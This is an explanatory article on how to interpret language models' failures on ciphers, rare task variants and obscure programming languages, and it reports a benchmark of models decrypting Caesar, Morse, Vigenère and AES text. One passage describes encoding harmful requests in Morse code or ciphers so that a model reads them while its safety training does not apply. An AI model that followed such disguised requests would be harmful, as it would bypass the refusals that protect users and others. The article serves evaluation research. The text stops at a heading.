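# What language models' failures on encrypted and out-of-distribution inputs show about what they have learned

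## What counts as an encrypted or out-of-distribution input?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, translate and write software in this way. Researchers also give them deliberately strange inputs, such as messages in cipher, everyday tasks with one detail changed, and programming problems in languages that almost nobody uses. A model may fail on such an input because it learned a familiar pattern instead of an available general method. The failure could also have other causes, such as the difficulty of the task. Telling these causes apart depends largely on what was unfamiliar about the input, and on how anyone outside the company that built the model could know.

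### How a language model reads and writes text

Developers train a language model mainly by next-token prediction. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The passages come from a vast collection of internet text, including computer code. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training still affects how well a model does arithmetic or translation. In later, shorter stages, developers teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The training distribution is the range of text and tasks in all this material, together with how often each occurs.

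The pieces of text are called tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes the usual vocabulary as containing common words such as "is", frequent fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and single characters as a fallback for everything else. Byte pair encoding builds a vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. In a toy example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), "t" and "a" become "ta", then "ta" and "l" become "tal". Frequent words end up as one token, while rare strings stay split into several. Simon Willison shows that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, turns "The dog eats the apples" into five tokens, one per word, numbered 464, 3290, 25365, 262 and 22514. The model receives only these numbers, which are different for "The" and "the".

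There are two common ways to help a model without retraining it. The first is to put a few solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, use the term "in-context learning" for cases where a model is supposed to pick up a task from such examples with no change to its parameters. A prompt without examples is "zero-shot", and one with a few is "few-shot". The second is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so the model can do a long calculation as a series of short ones.

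### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent or very rare in training. Hupkes and colleagues give a formal version. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the correct output, and split their joint probability in two:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs occur and how often, and p(y | x) describes the task, because it determines the right answer to each input. A test is out of distribution if either factor differs from training. A change in p(x) alone is a covariate shift, a change in p(y | x) alone is a label shift, and a change in both is a full shift.

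It helps to sort unusual inputs to language models by what has changed from the point of view of the person posing the problem. Sometimes a known problem arrives in an unfamiliar surface form. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked models to solve 80 ordinary programming problems in languages such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like the dialogue of a play. In principle a programmer can express any algorithm in these languages, so every problem stays solvable. But the new form also makes the problems harder, because the languages' inventors made them awkward on purpose, which would slow down even a learner who had seen them often.

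A rare variant of a known task keeps the procedure but changes its parameters. McCoy and colleagues tested "multiply by 9/5 and add 32", which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet, and "multiply by 7/5 and add 31", which is no harder but has no particular use. The number 328 should give 622.4 under the common rule and 490.2 under the rare one. If the input were only the number, this would be a label shift, meaning that the same input has different right answers. Because the prompt also states the rule, each input has one right answer, and the rare rule only makes the input uncommon. Hupkes and colleagues note that prompting often turns label shifts into uncommon inputs in this way.

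Finally, a new task requires a procedure that doesn't closely resemble anything in training. Clear examples are scarce for models trained on much of the internet. Hupkes and colleagues mention one of the clearest, an experiment that pretrained a model on music and then tested whether this helped it learn human language.

The same string can fall under different headings depending on the instruction. A message in a rare cipher is a rare variant of a known task if the instruction is "decode this", and a known problem in unfamiliar form if the instruction is "answer the question hidden in this". How strange an input looks to a human reader is also a poor guide to how unfamiliar it is to a model. Few people can read Morse code, for example, but it appears on many web pages. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that broad training makes many inputs less unusual to a model, and that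 a model can look robust only because a test resembles its training data.

### Estimating rarity from outside

All of these definitions refer to the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect for most leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies in which researchers claim a gap between training and test data without checking that it exists.

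Researchers therefore use counts from public text as a proxy for frequency in the training data. McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a large open collection of web text. The phrase "in alphabetical order" occurred 95,492 times and "in reverse alphabetical order" 629 times, so they estimated that the common variant was about 150 times as frequent as the rare one. For ciphers, they searched for names such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot-13" and read the hits by hand to remove irrelevant ones, such as references to a gene called ROT2. They also tried searching for enciphered words directly, but gave up because such words can appear in ordinary text with other meanings. For example, moving every letter of "stop" back one place gives "rsno", which appears in C4 as an abbreviation of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

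McCoy and colleagues acknowledge the assumptions behind these counts: that C4 resembles the undisclosed training data, that their search phrases catch a representative sample, and that the variants people mention often are also the ones they illustrate often. They could check only a little of this. Four versions of Pig Latin, a children's word game, had the same order of frequency in C4 and in the Pile, another public collection. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't evidence about the undisclosed training data.

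Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 GitHub projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. These differences are so large that a moderate error in using project counts as a proxy for training data hardly matters. They also argue that developers have little reason to add Shakespeare programs in later stages of training, because nobody earns money from them. This argument is reasonable for obscure programming languages but weaker for ciphers, because a short script can encipher any amount of text with any setting. Counting web pages would not reveal whether a developer had trained a model on such text.

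Researchers can avoid proxies by training a model themselves, though the result is only a toy model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 and presumably free of spelling mistakes. Training a model from scratch on these stories exposes it to essentially no typos, so typos can be classed as out of distribution with very little guesswork.

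### Encodings, classical ciphers and modern encryption

"Encrypted" covers methods that have little in common except that their output looks like gibberish. An encoding is a public way of rewriting text that uses no secret. A cipher is a rule for turning readable text (plaintext) into disguised text (ciphertext), and it normally depends on a secret setting called the key. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, tested models on nine methods, including the five below.

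| Method | Kind | Key | Possible keys | "dog" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | encoding | none | – | -.. --- --. |
| Atbash | classical cipher | none: the alphabet runs backwards | 1 | wlt |
| Caesar | classical cipher | size of the shift | 26, counting a shift of zero | grj (shift of 3) |
| Vigenère | classical cipher | a keyword of *m* letters | 26^m | vsi (keyword SECRETKEY) |
| AES | modern encryption | 128 random bits | 2^128 | a block of 16 bytes with no visible pattern |

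Atbash is traditionally called a cipher, but it has only one setting, so anyone who recognises it can read it. In that respect it is closer to Morse code than to the Vigenère cipher, which requires a key.

A Caesar cipher is easy to work by hand. With a shift of 3, each letter moves three places forward in the alphabet: *a* becomes *d*, *b* becomes *e*, and at the end *x*, *y* and *z* wrap round to *a*, *b* and *c*. Take Willison's sentence again. In "The", *t* goes to *w*, *h* to *k* and *e* to *h*. The whole sentence comes out like this:

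- Plaintext: The dog eats the apples
- Ciphertext: Wkh grj hdwv wkh dssohv

Moving every letter back three places restores the original text. A reader who does not know the shift can try all 25 possible shifts, or notice that "wkh" appears twice and guess that it stands for "the".

Vigenère removes that clue. Each letter of the keyword sets the shift for one letter of the message, and the keyword repeats along the message. With the keyword SECRETKEY, the first "the" in the sentence becomes "llg" and the second becomes "xjv". There are about 5.4 trillion possible nine-letter keywords, though long messages still contain statistical patterns that an analyst can exploit. AES, a standard method for protecting data today, mixes the whole block of text with the key over many rounds. Its output is meant to give no usable clue to anyone without the key, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys.

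Encrypting a sentence also changes how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits it up, which is not a problem for a person working with pencil and paper. The plain sentence was five tokens. Strings such as "hdwv" and "dssohv" are so rare in ordinary text that byte pair encoding has not merged them into single tokens, so the tokenizer splits them into single characters or fragments of a few letters. These fragments don't follow word boundaries, and they rarely appear next to each other in training text. Maskey and colleagues found that Caesar text also took about two and a half times as many tokens as plain text. This handicaps the model but does not completely hide the letters from it. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, it got 99.9% right. Those were everyday words, however, and the model may not spell fragments of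 ciphertext as well.

### Under-generalisation, memorisation and lack of skill

The term under-generalisation was used earlier in the study of child language. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Undergeneralization* gives the example of a child who uses "dog" only for the family pet. The child has learned something true about the word but applies it too narrowly. Similarly, a language model under-generalises when it learns a rule only for familiar cases, although the rule holds for a wider class.

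*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports an unusually clear example of out-of-distribution input. The network had trained on many small rules whose outputs were two to eight words long. Given examples, it could learn a new rule that repeats a word any number of times from two to eight, but not one that repeats a word nine times.

*Learned or Memorized* (2026) describes memorisation in a narrow sense, where a model reproduces training text word for word. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, also reports a looser form, where a model assembles an answer from several partly overlapping passages. This looser form makes the boundary with generalisation less clear, and the survey treats diagnosing memorisation from outside the model as a major difficulty.

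When a model fails to decode a Caesar message with a shift of 7, only its results on other shifts and other sentences can distinguish three possible explanations. If it can decode only famous sentences whose enciphered versions are on the web, it has memorised them. If it can decode any new sentence at a shift of 13 but none at 7, it under-generalises. McCoy and colleagues found a gap of this kind between shifts of 13 and 2. If it fails at every shift, it lacks the skill.

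The design of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, does not make under-generalisation inevitable. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes transformers trained on simple linear functions from a limited range of directions. Such a network can fail by defaulting to the nearest function from its training. Once the range reached roughly 120 of a possible 180 degrees, however, the networks did well in every direction, including those left out of training.

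### A test of learning and a means of attack

Researchers put disguised text to two main uses. One is to test what a model has learned. Sometimes the test is the decoding, as in the work of McCoy and of Maskey and their colleagues. In other studies, the cipher keeps the model from recognising the language and recalling what it already knows about it. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) asks models to work out features of a language's grammar from pairs of translated sentences. Enciphering 127 languages cut the rate at which Gemma 4 could name them from 64% to zero. The sentences in the prompt made a clear difference only when the languages were enciphered. Going from 16 pairs to 128 then raised Gemma 4's accuracy by 2.8 points, a small gain but one that recall can hardly explain. *Rashid* (2026) uses enciphered languages for the same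 purpose and directly tests whether a model can undo the cipher. The model's attempts were about as close to the original text as chance would give.

The other use of encrypted inputs is to attack models. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with examples in plain language. An attacker may rewrite such a request in Morse code or a simple cipher, in the hope that the model can read it but its safety training does not apply. Researchers call this gap mismatched generalisation. Skill at decoding makes a model more vulnerable to this attack, so Maskey and colleagues interpret low decryption scores as a sign of resistance.

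The two uses can interfere with each other. The blog Invent with Python (2026) tested models with a harmless message in rot-13 (a Caesar shift of 13) that asked the model to call the user Christopher. An OpenAI model thought for seven seconds and replied "Yes, Christopher." Claude returned only a notice that it could not respond, and the help page linked from the notice warns that cipher-like text can set off its safety filters by mistake. A tester who scored that notice as a failure to decode would have measured the safety filter rather than the model's ability to decode.

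## When does failure show that something was not learned?

A safety filter is only one of the things that can stop a model from decoding a cipher it is able to read. Suppose a model returns nonsense for a Caesar message with a shift of 7. It follows that the model never learned the general method of shifting letters only if five other claims are true:

1. The prompt contains enough information to solve the task, and solving it takes a feasible amount of work.
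2. The model understood the instruction.
3. The format, the tokens and the room for working were adequate.
4. The unfamiliar version needs the same skill as the familiar one.
5. No better prompt or procedure would have produced the right answer.

If any of these is false, the nonsense may have another explanation. Researchers can often settle mathematically whether a task is solvable, and they can test whether the model understood the instruction. But they can't show conclusively that no better prompt exists, so the conclusion that the model hasn't learned something is always somewhat provisional.

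### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" and has merely slipped. People also lose their way in sentences like "The cat that the dog that the boy fed chased ran away", because three unfinished clauses overload their working memory. But an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin does lack the knowledge.

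Psychologists separate these cases by changing the test so that the suspected obstacle no longer matters. Babies drop their toys, perhaps because they don't know that things fall, or perhaps just because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone describes experiments that required no hand control. Infants watched puppet shows and looked longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating ones surprised them. The same strategy can also confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

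Firestone argues that researchers should take the same care with machines, and shows that some odd failures of image-recognition networks look less odd when they do. Some networks confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle", but they could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Limits like this do not explain every failure. Nine networks learned to judge whether two shapes touch, or whether one encloses the other, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes are the same. Poor visual acuity could not explain this, and neither could a restricted list of labels, since there were only two possible answers. Firestone therefore concludes that this difference from human vision is deep.

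Another of these cases needs more caution as evidence of what a particular model has learned. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. When researchers trained networks on images in which texture gave no clue to the answer, those networks used shape. Firestone infers that the original networks were capable of using shape but had no need to. The experiment shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, but one trained only on ordinary photographs may not have learned to. Similarly, if developers retrained a language model on shift-7 messages until it could decode them, they would show that the skill is learnable, but not that the model already had it.

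Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to language models. They tested models on familiar tasks under changed rules, such as addition in base 9, and hypothesized that people have the competence to adapt to such changes but may need enough time to show it. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human ability. Few people could decipher 300 letters by hand without a mistake, so an occasional mistake by a model is weak evidence that it lacks the method.

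The distinction between lacking an ability and failing to show it can also become an excuse, because anyone can explain away any failure by saying that the ability is hidden. It is useful only when the suspected obstacle is specific enough to test. For example, if the suspected obstacle is a limit on output length, a tester can raise the limit and check whether the model then succeeds.

### How much ciphertext fixes the answer

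Solvability is the first thing to check, because a fair prompt doesn't help when a question has no findable answer. If the prompt states both the cipher and the key, there is exactly one answer, even when the message is three random letters. The question may not be solvable when the model has to work out the key.

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) showed how to estimate how much ciphertext is needed to identify the key. Most wrong keys turn a long ciphertext into something that isn't English, so each additional letter eliminates some of them. This works because English is redundant, so its letters are partly predictable from one another. For example, *u* almost always follows *q*. A letter picked at random from 26 carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are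 equally likely. A letter in ordinary English carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy *D*.

The uncertainty about the key is its entropy, H(K). When all keys are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. After *N* letters, roughly 2^(H(K) − DN) keys still produce sensible English. That number falls to one when

N = H(K) / D

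This length is the unicity distance. The table applies the formula to three of the ciphers from the previous section and to simple substitution, which replaces each letter according to a scrambled alphabet.

| Cipher | Possible keys | Key entropy H(K) | Letters needed, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 26 | 4.7 bits | 2 |
| Vigenère with a nine-letter keyword | 26^9 | 42.3 bits | 14 |
| Simple substitution | 26! (about 4 × 10^26) | 88.4 bits | 28 |
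| AES with a 128-bit key | 2^128 | 128 bits | 40 |

These figures are averages, and a particular message can need more. Shannon took the text "creases to" from a random point in a book, which fell inside the word "increases". A Caesar cipher allows 26 readings of any ciphertext, and Shannon calculated the probability of each from tables of English letter frequencies. After three letters, four readings were still plausible, "cre", "lan", "per" and "tiv". After four letters, two remained, and the wrong one, "pern", was more probable at 63% than the right one, "crea", at 37%. The correct reading became clear only with the fifth letter. So a perfect codebreaker who saw just four letters would have answered "pern", and a grader would have marked this as a failure to decode.

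The estimate for simple substitution agrees well with experience. Shannon assumed a lower redundancy of about 2.3 bits per letter, for which the formula alone would give 38 letters. But a short message doesn't contain every letter of the alphabet, so only part of the key matters, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 27. In practice, a cryptogram of 30 letters nearly always has one solution, while one of 20 letters usually has several that are easy to find.

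Not telling the model which cipher was used adds little uncertainty. Shannon treated the choice of method as part of the key. Choosing among nine equally likely methods adds log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, equal to the redundancy of one more letter. This calculation assumes that the model knows all nine methods.

The plaintext matters more. A string of random letters has no redundancy, so no amount of ciphertext would reveal even a Caesar shift. Text full of abbreviations or unusual names has more redundancy than random letters but less than ordinary prose. Shannon estimated that deleting the vowels from a message before enciphering it would make the unicity distance three or four times as long. Testers can guard against ambiguous ciphertexts in advance by using messages much longer than the unicity distance and checking short ones for other sensible readings, which for a Caesar cipher means looking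 at 25 alternatives.

### Why AES stays unreadable without the key

Unicity distance assumes a codebreaker with unlimited time. By this measure, an AES message of a few dozen letters would be a fair test, because only one key turns it into sensible English. (AES encrypts bytes, which carry more redundancy than letters, so the true figure is lower than 40.) Shannon treated the work involved as a separate matter, which he called practical secrecy.

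A computer that tried a trillion AES keys every second would need about 5 × 10^18 years on average to find the right one. But a large number of keys is not enough to make a cipher safe. Shannon calculated that trying the keys of a simple substitution cipher at one per microsecond would take trillions of years, yet people solve these ciphers by hand by testing part of the key at a time. A solver guesses that the most common symbol stands for *e*, checks whether plausible words begin to appear, and keeps or drops the guess. Each test eliminates an enormous number of keys. If every test eliminated half of those remaining, about 88 tests would be enough. The Vigenère cipher has the same weakness, because a guess at two or three letters of the keyword can be checked elsewhere in the message.

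Shannon recommended ciphers in which each piece of the message depends on much of the key in a complicated way. In AES, which works like this, a key with one wrong bit produces garbage that looks no closer to the message than the output of any other wrong key, so a solver can't tell when a guess is almost right.

Cryptographers express this aim through computational indistinguishability. Take two sources of strings, *X* and *Y*, that depend on a size *n*, such as the length of the key. Let *A* be an algorithm that receives a string from one of them and outputs 1 or 0. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient *A*, the difference

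| Pr[A(X) = 1] − Pr[A(Y) = 1] |

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any power of *n*. For encryption, *X* produces ciphertexts and *Y* produces random strings of the same length.

Any model that could read such ciphertexts would break this condition. A tester could give the model either an encryption of a known sentence or random bytes. If the model's replies matched the sentence more often when it received ciphertext, the tester could use the replies to tell ciphertext from random bytes. So if no feasible procedure can tell the two apart, no feasible model can decode the messages, whatever it has learned. Strictly, the definition covers families of ciphers whose keys can grow, while AES has fixed key sizes. For AES, cryptographers rely on the absence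 of any known feasible attack when people use it properly.

For some ciphers, training a model on many ciphertexts with their solutions would not teach it to decrypt. Kearns and Valiant explained why in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994). In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes a program for encrypting messages and keeps secret the extra information needed to decrypt them. Kearns and Valiant treat an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm. The eavesdropper can choose any message *x* and run the public program to get the ciphertext f(x), which gives a solved example, (f(x), x). The eavesdropper can make as many examples as computing time allows, so if they were enough to learn decryption, the cipher would not be secure.

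Kearns and Valiant use a standard definition of learning from examples. An algorithm receives random examples of an unknown rule from some class and must, with probability greater than 1 − δ, output a hypothesis whose error rate is below ε. Its running time must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, and it must succeed for every rule in the class and every distribution of examples. They proved that an algorithm that could learn logical formulae in this sense would also break the RSA cipher and factor certain large numbers that experts believe are infeasible to factor. The same holds for finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of states, and for a simplified kind of neural network.

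The proof covers any form of hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, which would include a transformer's parameters. It holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. Kearns and Valiant call the learning problem "fair" because the rule that the learner misses is compact, since the recipient uses it to decrypt every message. They contrast it with the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is a table of random bits as long as the messages, so there is no compact rule to find. A short general method can therefore exist that no efficient learner can find, even when unlimited examples are available.

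The theorem concerns the hardest rules in each class as problems grow. Many individual rules in the same classes are easy to learn, and a Caesar cipher is not hard in this sense. The theorem also depends on unproven assumptions, and recent AI discoveries give reason to question some assumptions of this kind. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours of a break of RSA in late November 2026 were false. The rumours arose from results found by an Anthropic model, including a new quantum attack on two newer standards that poses no immediate threat. Days later, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026), the US National Security Agency said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems. Testers who call a cipher unsolvable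 are therefore relying on present knowledge. Still, finding a new attack through mathematical research is a very different task from decoding one message in a prompt.

A score of zero on the AES messages of Maskey and colleagues is not evidence that a model failed to generalise. But their RSA messages used the modulus 3233, which is easy to factor into 53 and 61, so the difficulty of breaking real RSA doesn't explain a failure on those messages.

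### Instructions, format and difficulty

A model can fail a solvable task by attempting a different one. In the base-9 test, it might overlook the instruction and add in base 10. Wu and colleagues count this as a failure, though not necessarily a failure at base-9 addition. To control for it, they ask a much easier question that depends on the same instruction, such as which number follows 8. They had to judge by intuition which questions are easier. For a Caesar cipher, a tester could ask the model to encipher a single letter as a similar check. Testers should count refusals and safety notices separately.

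Tokenization can also cause failures. A model receives ciphertext as irregular fragments, so it may have learned the decoding method but misidentify the letters. A tester can check for this by asking it to spell out the ciphertext one letter at a time without decoding it. Mistakes on this task make its decoding score hard to interpret. If it spells the text perfectly and still can't decode it, tokenization is unlikely to be the main problem. The tester can also put spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token.

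A model can also fail because the reply limit leaves too little room for its working. Maskey and colleagues limited replies to 1,536 tokens, and their longer messages had about 300 characters. A model that wrote one short line per character, at around five tokens per line, would use some 1,500 tokens before it could write out the answer. Testers can address this by raising the limit and reporting how many replies reached it. The problem is greater for long calculations. With the key in the prompt, AES becomes solvable, but the model has to carry out ten rounds of exact operations on 16 bytes. To interpret a failure, a tester would need to know how well the model handles an equally long calculation of a familiar kind.

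The hardest of these objections to answer is that the unfamiliar version may be more difficult. Wu and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of their altered tasks to the originals, but they concede that this isn't always possible and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For example, base 11 has one more digit symbol than base 10, and sums written in base 9 are longer on average.

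In one task, Wu and colleagues asked models for a particular note of a famous tune, either in its usual key or in another one. A model that represents the tune as a pattern of steps on the scale can answer equally easily in any key, but a model that has stored it only in its usual key must recall the note and then transpose it, as many musicians do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra step could explain a lower score, but add that needing it may itself be a sign of overfitting to the usual key.

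That reply is only partly convincing. A model that recalls the tune correctly and transposes it correctly does have a general method, although a roundabout one. If it gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both right 81% of the time, so a drop from 90% to 81% would not show that any skill was missing. Testers can measure the two steps separately and multiply the results. If the model's score on the combined task is far below the product, the number of steps is not the whole explanation. A better test is to compare tasks with the same number of steps, such as the common and rare conversion rules in the previous section, which differed only in their constants.

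### Whether a better prompt would have worked

A model may fail because of how it was prompted, not because it hasn't learned the task. Wu and colleagues accept that a more carefully designed prompt might remove the gap in performance between familiar and altered tasks, and that no one can feasibly rule this out. They consider it unlikely because the gap appeared across 11 tasks with different prompts and, in most cases, persisted when they asked the models to think step by step. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 solved examples of addition narrowed the gap, but a substantial difference remained in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the benefit of further examples was levelling off.

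The levelling off is good evidence that more examples of the same kind would not have closed the gap. It is much weaker evidence that other kinds of help, such as longer reasoning, repeated attempts or feedback on mistakes, would have failed. Wu and colleagues say it is arguable whether their tests gave the models enough opportunity to work through the problems. They also tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4, so we can't assume that the models of late 2026 have the same ceiling.

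Solved examples in the prompt also change what a success means. A model that decodes shift-7 messages after seeing 16 solved examples may have already known the general method, or it may have learned the rule from the prompt. Giving the model tools changes the test even more, because a program can then do the deciphering.

Testers can't try every prompt, so it helps to decide beforehand how much effort to spend, and to spend the same effort on a task the model is known to be able to do. If their methods bring out the known ability but not the doubtful one, the failure is stronger evidence that the model didn't learn the doubtful one. A tester who has never obtained a correct answer on any similar task may just be bad at eliciting them.

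### How much one failure should count

The five claims are rarely certain, so it is more useful to ask how far a failure should shift the odds. Bayes' theorem gives the answer. Write *F* for a failure, *N* for "the model has not learned the method" and *L* for "the model has learned it". Then

P(N | F) = P(F | N) P(N) / [P(F | N) P(N) + P(F | L) P(L)]

Suppose a tester thinks that *N* and *L* are equally likely to begin with. A model without the method fails 99% of the time, since lucky guesses are rare. A model with the method also fails 40% of the time, because of confusing instructions, awkward tokens or a short output limit. After one failure, the probability that the model has not learned the method is

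0.99 × 0.5 / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5) = 0.71

The 99% in this illustration is the chance that a model without the method fails. It is easy to misread as the chance that a model that fails lacks the method, which overrates the failure. Suppose the tester rewrites the instructions, spaces out the letters and removes the output limit, and a model with the method then fails only 5% of the time. A failure would then be much stronger evidence that the model lacks the method.

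| Test | Failure rate if not learned | Failure rate if learned | Probability of "not learned" after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar message, no controls | 99% | 40% | 71% |
| Caesar message, with controls | 99% | 5% | 95% |
| AES message without the key | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Every model fails on AES, whether or not it has learned to handle ciphers. A failure therefore leaves the probability that a model has learned to handle them at 50%, where it started.

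The conclusion also depends on how likely the tester considered a missing method before the test. A tester who put that chance at only 10% should raise it to 22% after an uncontrolled failure and to 69% after a controlled one.

Repeating a flawed test may add very little evidence. If the 40% is the chance of an independent slip on each attempt, a second failure raises the probability from 71% to 86%. But if it is the chance that some setting, such as the output limit, blocks every answer, a model that failed once for that reason will fail every time. A hundred failures would then leave the probability at about 71%, so changing the test would be more informative than repeating it.

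A success shifts the odds much further than a failure does. On the uncontrolled test, a model with the method succeeds 60% of the time and a model without it 1% of the time, so one correct answer makes it 98% likely that the model has learned the method. This depends on the 1% being right. It could be far too low for a famous quotation whose enciphered form is on the web, because a model without the method could recall the answer.

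Testers can use a familiar version of a task to estimate how often a model that has learned the method would still fail. Suppose a model decodes shift-13 messages 95% of the time, and is then tested on shift-7 messages with the same length, layout and output limit. Obstacles common to both shifts cause failure at most about 5% of the time, so a much higher failure rate at shift 7 must come from something that differs between the two shifts.

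## How well do models decrypt text?

Maskey and colleagues encrypted the same 501 texts in nine ways, which makes it easier to compare how models handle familiar and unfamiliar ciphers. They asked seven language models to decrypt the resulting 4,509 items. The study came out in November 2025, but six of the seven models date from 2024, so the scores mostly reflect an earlier generation.

### The nine methods and the scoring

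ChatGPT and Claude wrote most of the texts: 76 short ones of up to 100 characters, 68 long ones of about 300, and others sorted by subject or genre, such as medicine or famous quotations. Another 68 texts, half Shakespearean and half in regional English, came from human-written collections.

Five of the nine methods are Morse code, Atbash, Caesar, Vigenère and AES. The Caesar shift was always 3. Bacon's cipher replaces each letter with five A's and B's, so that N becomes ABBAB. Playfair encrypts letters two at a time, using a 5 × 5 grid arranged according to a key. RSA is a public-key cipher. Rail Fence keeps every letter but changes the order. The sender writes the message in a zigzag, here over three rows, and then copies out one row after another. For "The dog eats the apples", without spaces, the zigzag looks like this:

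```
T . . . O . . . T . . . E . . . L . .
. H . D . G . A . S . H . A . P . E .
. . E . . . E . . . T . . . P . . . S
```

The ciphertext is TOTELHDGASHAPEEETPS.

Maskey and colleagues used two prompts. In the zero-shot prompt, they asked the model to work out the method and decode the message, and mentioned several families of cipher. In the few-shot prompt, they listed the nine possible methods and gave one solved example of each. Neither prompt included a key, and the limit of 1,536 tokens per reply applied to both. The only reasoning model was o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to work through problems at length before answering. It has scores only for the few-shot prompt.

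The strictest of the three main measures is exact match, the share of replies that reproduce the original text. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words the reply shares with the original. The third is a similarity score based on the Levenshtein distance *L*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other:

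similarity = 1 − L / (length of the longer text)

Gemini, for example, decoded "Success is the sum of small efforts" as "uvwxyz is the sum of small efforts". Correcting the first word takes six edits and the sentence has 35 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 6/35, or 0.83, although the exact-match score is zero. Unrelated texts also share some letters by chance. When Maskey and colleagues tested "lorem ipsum" filler text as if it were an answer, it scored 0.18 or 0.19 under every method, so they treat about 0.19 as the floor for a completely wrong answer.

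### What the models could read

The table gives exact-match scores. The last column compares the length of the disguised text in tokens with that of the plain text, using GPT-4's tokenizer.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, zero-shot | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | o4-mini, few-shot | Token inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (shift 3) | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 2.5 × |
| Atbash | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 2.4 × |
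| Morse | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 6.9 × |
| Bacon | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.9 × |
| Rail Fence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 2.3 × |
| Playfair | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.3 × |
| Vigenère | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 2.4 × |
| RSA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 13.7 × |
| AES | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.8 × |

The other three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two from the French company Mistral, never scored above 0.09 on any method when given no examples. The smaller Mistral model often had trouble following the instructions.

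One solved example per method raised GPT-4o's Caesar score from 0.66 to 0.90. Maskey and colleagues interpret this as learning the substitution from a single example. But GPT-4o could already decode most Caesar messages without help, so the example may only have shown it which cipher to expect. On Atbash, the example raised the score only from 0.12 to 0.17.

The models also had to name the cipher used for each message. Claude did so correctly for 39% of messages without examples and 66% with them, but its overall exact match stayed at 0.32. GPT-4o's identification rate rose from 38% to 68%, while its exact match rose only from 0.18 to 0.22. Failing to recognise the cipher was therefore an obstacle, but removing that obstacle for many messages did little to improve decryption.

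### Partial decryption

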